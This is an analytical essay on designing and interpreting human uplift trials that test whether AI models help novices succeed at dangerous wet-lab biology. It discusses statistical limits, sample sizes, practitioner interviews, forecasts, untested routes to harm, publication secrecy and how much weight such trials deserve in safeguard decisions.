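A limit on uplift can be a ratio or a number of percentage points. The wet-lab result is a difference of −1.4 percentage points, with a 95% interval of about −10 to +7, which excludes a gain of 10 points but not one of 5. Points are easier to connect to the number of people who could do harm, while ratios are easier to compare across tasks. If the starting rate is uncertain, setting a limit on both is safer.

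Forecasts are one way to link the limit to actual danger. Parry and colleagues asked 77 forecasters for the chance that a human-caused outbreak, deliberate or accidental, would kill at least 100,000 people or do $1 trillion of damage in 2028. The median answer was 0.3%. It rose to 0.7% when the forecasters imagined a 2026 repeat of the trial in which 25% of the AI arm and 5% of the control arm completed the core tasks. A government unwilling to accept that increase would need a limit well below 5.

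These numbers are a rough guide at best. The middle half of the original forecasts ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range. The forecasters were also describing a world in which AI had become generally more capable, not estimating what one release would add.

Ruling out a modest uplift takes a very large trial. The number of people needed in each arm is about

n = (1.960 + 1.282)² × [(1 − p₁)/p₁ + (1 − p₂)/p₂] ÷ (ln M − ln R)²

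where p₁ and p₂ are the success rates without and with AI, M is the limit and R is the true risk ratio. The formula gives a 90% chance that the upper end of the 95% interval will fall below M. With the wet-lab trial's 6.6% success rate in the control arm, it gives:

| Largest tolerable uplift | People per arm if AI has no effect | People per arm if AI multiplies success by 1.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 619 | 1,405 |
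| 3 | 247 | 373 |
| 5 | 115 | 144 |

The trial had only 76 and 77 people in its two arms, so it ruled out a tripling partly by luck. With a trial this small and a task this hard, a developer that insists on ruling out a doubling will almost never get a clear pass, even for a harmless model. The developer can pay for a much larger trial, measure partial progress, or accept that the trial alone cannot justify weaker safeguards.

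### What practitioners find difficult

Paskov and colleagues, in a study led from RAND, asked 16 people who run these trials what goes wrong. They approached 53 people in all, and only one of the 16 worked for an AI company. The 16 trials they discussed had between fewer than 20 and nearly 5,000 participants, with a median of 110, and seven of them concerned misuse. The researchers sorted the answers into nine challenges and rated how far each one is specific to large language models:

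| Rating | Challenges |
|---|---|
| Familiar from other trials, and the usual remedies mostly work | Tasks cover only some routes to harm; suitable participants are hard to recruit; documentation is incomplete; results are hard to apply to other models and later dates |
| Familiar, but the usual remedies are inadequate | Choosing a control; participants' uneven and changing skill with AI; contamination and shared tips; expectancy effects |
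| Specific to language models | The model can change during the trial |

The ratings are the researchers' own judgement, and they measure novelty rather than importance. All four challenges in the first row affect how a decision-maker should read a finished trial. The rating seems generous for the last one. When a result may not apply to a new drug, researchers can run another trial, but new AI models arrive faster than anyone can run trials on them.

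The interviewees proposed nine kinds of solution, including agreed controls, training for participants, fixed model versions, measures against contamination, and statistical corrections after the trial. The other four are a shared library of standard tasks, AI agents to pilot a trial cheaply, controlled access to sensitive details, and the study of phased product launches, in which some customers get the AI earlier than others. A phased launch is a cheap way to measure productivity, but it is much less useful for measuring danger because serious attacks are rare and attackers hide their work.

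Kelly and colleagues turn many of the same concerns into 33 guidelines under five principles: construct validity, internal validity, external validity, statistics and transparency. Paskov and colleagues left statistics out of their framework because the practitioners had other concerns. That is surprising, since the main weakness of the wet-lab trial was that it had too few successes. The guidelines are a useful supplement to the interviews because they cover statistics. Kelly and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet tested whether following their guidelines improves research, and that small teams may lack the resources to follow them all.

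### Lessons from running the wet-lab trial

In five lessons published by METR, Luca Righetti, one of the trial's senior authors, says he does not think money is the main obstacle to running more trials. This one cost $1.9 million, which falls between the estimated costs of two well-known biology benchmarks ($0.4 million and $2.9 million). But it took a team of four more than a year, and few people can organize such work. Most of the costs are fixed, so adding another AI model to a trial is fairly easy once the participants are in place.

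Timing is harder because developers usually have only days or a few weeks between finishing a model's training and its planned release. Four leading models came out while the trial was running. Righetti therefore proposes a separate series of trials, about one every six months. Developers would still run quick benchmark tests on every model, and the trials would show whether benchmark scores remain a good guide to what people can do.

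This would be a clear improvement, but the evidence would still be old. The wet-lab sessions ended on 22 August 2025, and the paper is dated 18 February 2026, about six months later. With the same delay and a new trial every six months, the latest published result would describe what people had done with AI six months to a year earlier. Developers could see results sooner if the researchers shared them privately.

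Righetti's proposal assumes that a release is reasonably reversible. If a trial finds a large uplift, a developer can tighten the safeguards on a model that runs on its own servers, and a few months of extra risk may be tolerable. The developer can't do this for a model whose weights anyone can download, so it should have the trial result before releasing the weights.

Trials like this one could overstate or understate what AI would do outside the laboratory. They may understate it because participants are still learning to use AI, and because other companies may take months to build tools that make a model more useful. In this trial, 40% of the AI arm never uploaded an image, although a photograph might have helped a chatbot find the problem. Participants also had a fully equipped laboratory, a simplified version of the cloning task and no need to obtain materials. These conditions probably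 raised success in both arms, and they could bias the uplift in either direction, depending on whether AI would have helped with the work they removed. Hong and colleagues say that their results may not be a suitable estimate of worst-case risk.

If uplift keeps growing with practice, an eight-week trial understates it. Researchers could help show whether it does by continuing some trials for longer, or by randomly giving part of the AI arm extra coaching.

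### Forecasting results before they arrive

Righetti also recommends that people register their predictions before a trial ends, because otherwise almost any result can seem obvious afterwards. In the wet-lab trial, the median forecast was a gain of 15 percentage points, well outside the interval of −10 to +7. The result was therefore informative, even though it could not rule out a doubling.

Sixty-five forecasters estimated outbreak risk again after learning the result. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and 9 raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Their estimates also moved closer together, but the forecasters had seen one another's forecasts as well as the result, so the trial may be only part of the reason.

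The forecasters expected slow progress. Their median prediction for the AI arm was 7% success if researchers repeated the trial in 2026, and 11% in 2030. These predictions may prove too low, because they came before Rodriguez and colleagues reported that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that had held participants back.

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest a statistical forecast instead. Researchers would use past trials to estimate how uplift changes with benchmark scores, predict each new model's uplift from its scores, and run a new trial when the prediction crosses a threshold. The idea is sensible, but their list of public evaluations gives only nine uplift ratios, from several different tasks, which is too little data. Benchmarks may also predict uplift poorly. Mid-2025 models greatly improved novices' answers to computer-based questions in the study by Zhang and colleagues,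 while similar models had no clear effect on laboratory success.

A more useful commitment is for decision-makers to write down what they will do after each possible result. Righetti advises developers to build safeguards before a trial shows they are needed, because recent filters for dangerous requests probably took months to develop. A developer that waits for the result may have to choose between delaying a release and releasing without safeguards.

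### Routes to harm that nobody tested

Every trial has to limit what participants may attempt. One of the practitioners interviewed by Paskov and colleagues warned that finding no uplift on one route doesn't rule out uplift on the others. An attacker can choose a route, so the danger depends on the best one available. In an invented example with two routes, researchers test only the first:

| Route | Success without AI | Success with AI | Uplift |
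|---|---|---|---|
| Tested | 5% | 5.5% | 1.1 |
| Untested | 1% | 12% | 12 |

An attacker who picks the better route goes from a 5% chance of success to 12%, which is 2.4 times as high, while the trial shows almost no uplift. But a large uplift on an untested route does not always matter. If AI had raised success there from 1% to only 4%, the attacker would still do better on the first route and would gain very little from AI.

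Before a trial, experts can list the main routes and estimate the success rate on each without AI. Researchers can then test the routes where help from AI would matter most and report which ones they left out. Righetti notes that the wet-lab trial tested only whether AI lets novices do laboratory work they otherwise couldn't. Studying whether AI helps teams of experts design something new would be much harder, partly because there is no established procedure to score them against.

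### Results that stay secret

Three of the 16 trials that practitioners discussed with Paskov and colleagues were not expected to be published, for security or commercial reasons. Secrecy can be justified, since a detailed account of where novices fail and how AI helps them could assist an attacker. But it can also distort the public record. Suppose four of ten trials find a large uplift. If researchers publish all six reassuring results but withhold three of the worrying ones, only one of the seven published trials (14%) will show a large uplift, compared with 40% of all ten.

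Even published results often lack basic facts. One interviewee complained that developers' model reports may not include whether participants had a day or a week, or whether they took a multiple-choice exam or planned a project. Vaccaro and colleagues list trials in which Anthropic found uplift ratios of 2.5 for Claude Opus 4, which was statistically significant, and 1.7 for Claude Sonnet 4, which was not. They could not find a sample size for either. Without a sample size or a confidence interval, readers can't tell whether the trial ruled out a large effect for Sonnet 4 or was too small to detect one.

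Kelly and colleagues want researchers to deposit their data, materials and code in public repositories. Public release suits a writing trial but would be reckless for some biological trials. For dangerous topics, Vaccaro and colleagues propose that national AI safety institutes keep a secure register, where independent reviewers would check the plan before the trial starts. The institute could also use the register to identify trials that were run but whose results never appeared.

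The wet-lab trial used a milder arrangement, in which an advisory board of experts in biosecurity, virology and national security weighed the risks of publishing and authorized the paper. Two of the trial's funders had a representative on the board, including the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers. There is no sign that this affected the paper, but a board that can block publication should not include anyone with a commercial interest in the result.

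A report can almost always safely include the number of participants and their general background, the time allowed, what the control arm could use, the model version, the limit set in advance, and the uplift with its confidence interval. None of these facts would help someone carry out an attack, and together they let readers apply the non-inferiority rule themselves.

### How long a result lasts

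A reassuring result goes out of date faster than a worrying one. If novices with a 2025 model could complete a dangerous task, people with a better model and more practice probably can too, unless safeguards stop them. If the novices failed, later users may still succeed because they will have better models and more skill in using them.

A result should come with conditions for when it expires. It could expire after six months, or sooner if a new model does much better on its own than the tested one, or if someone releases a tool that makes the tested model easier to use for the task.

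Researchers can sometimes update an old trial without repeating it. Rodriguez and colleagues identified a computer-based step at which the 2025 models had given bad advice, then found that 2026 models handled it better. This removes one reason for the earlier failures, which is enough to stop treating the old result as reassurance about new models. It doesn't show how many more novices would now succeed, because they could still fail at the bench.

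### How much weight a trial deserves

The best argument for relying on trials is that benchmarks and expert forecasts predicted this trial's result poorly. By early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model was outscoring 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, so benchmarks could no longer show that models were too weak to be dangerous. Most experts expected AI to help novices far more than it did. Only a trial could show how often beginners succeed without AI and to what extent good answers lead to working samples.

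Each trial covers a few tasks, one group of people and one moment, which is a reason to be cautious about relying on a single result. Paskov and colleagues conclude that policy should rest on several studies with different designs. Righetti describes trials as perhaps "first among equals" and wants policymakers to consider all the available evidence.

How much evidence a decision needs depends on whether it would strengthen or weaken safeguards. Convincing evidence of a large uplift on a realistic task is enough to justify stronger safeguards, even if benchmark results suggest little risk. Weakening safeguards should require more: a trial that rules out an uplift above the limit set in advance, tests of what the model can do alone, and expert agreement that no untested route is more worrying. This approach will cause some false alarms. If any one of four independent tests can trigger stronger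 safeguards, and each has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 19%. Developers can limit the disruption by making the first response temporary and reviewing it once results from a larger trial are available.
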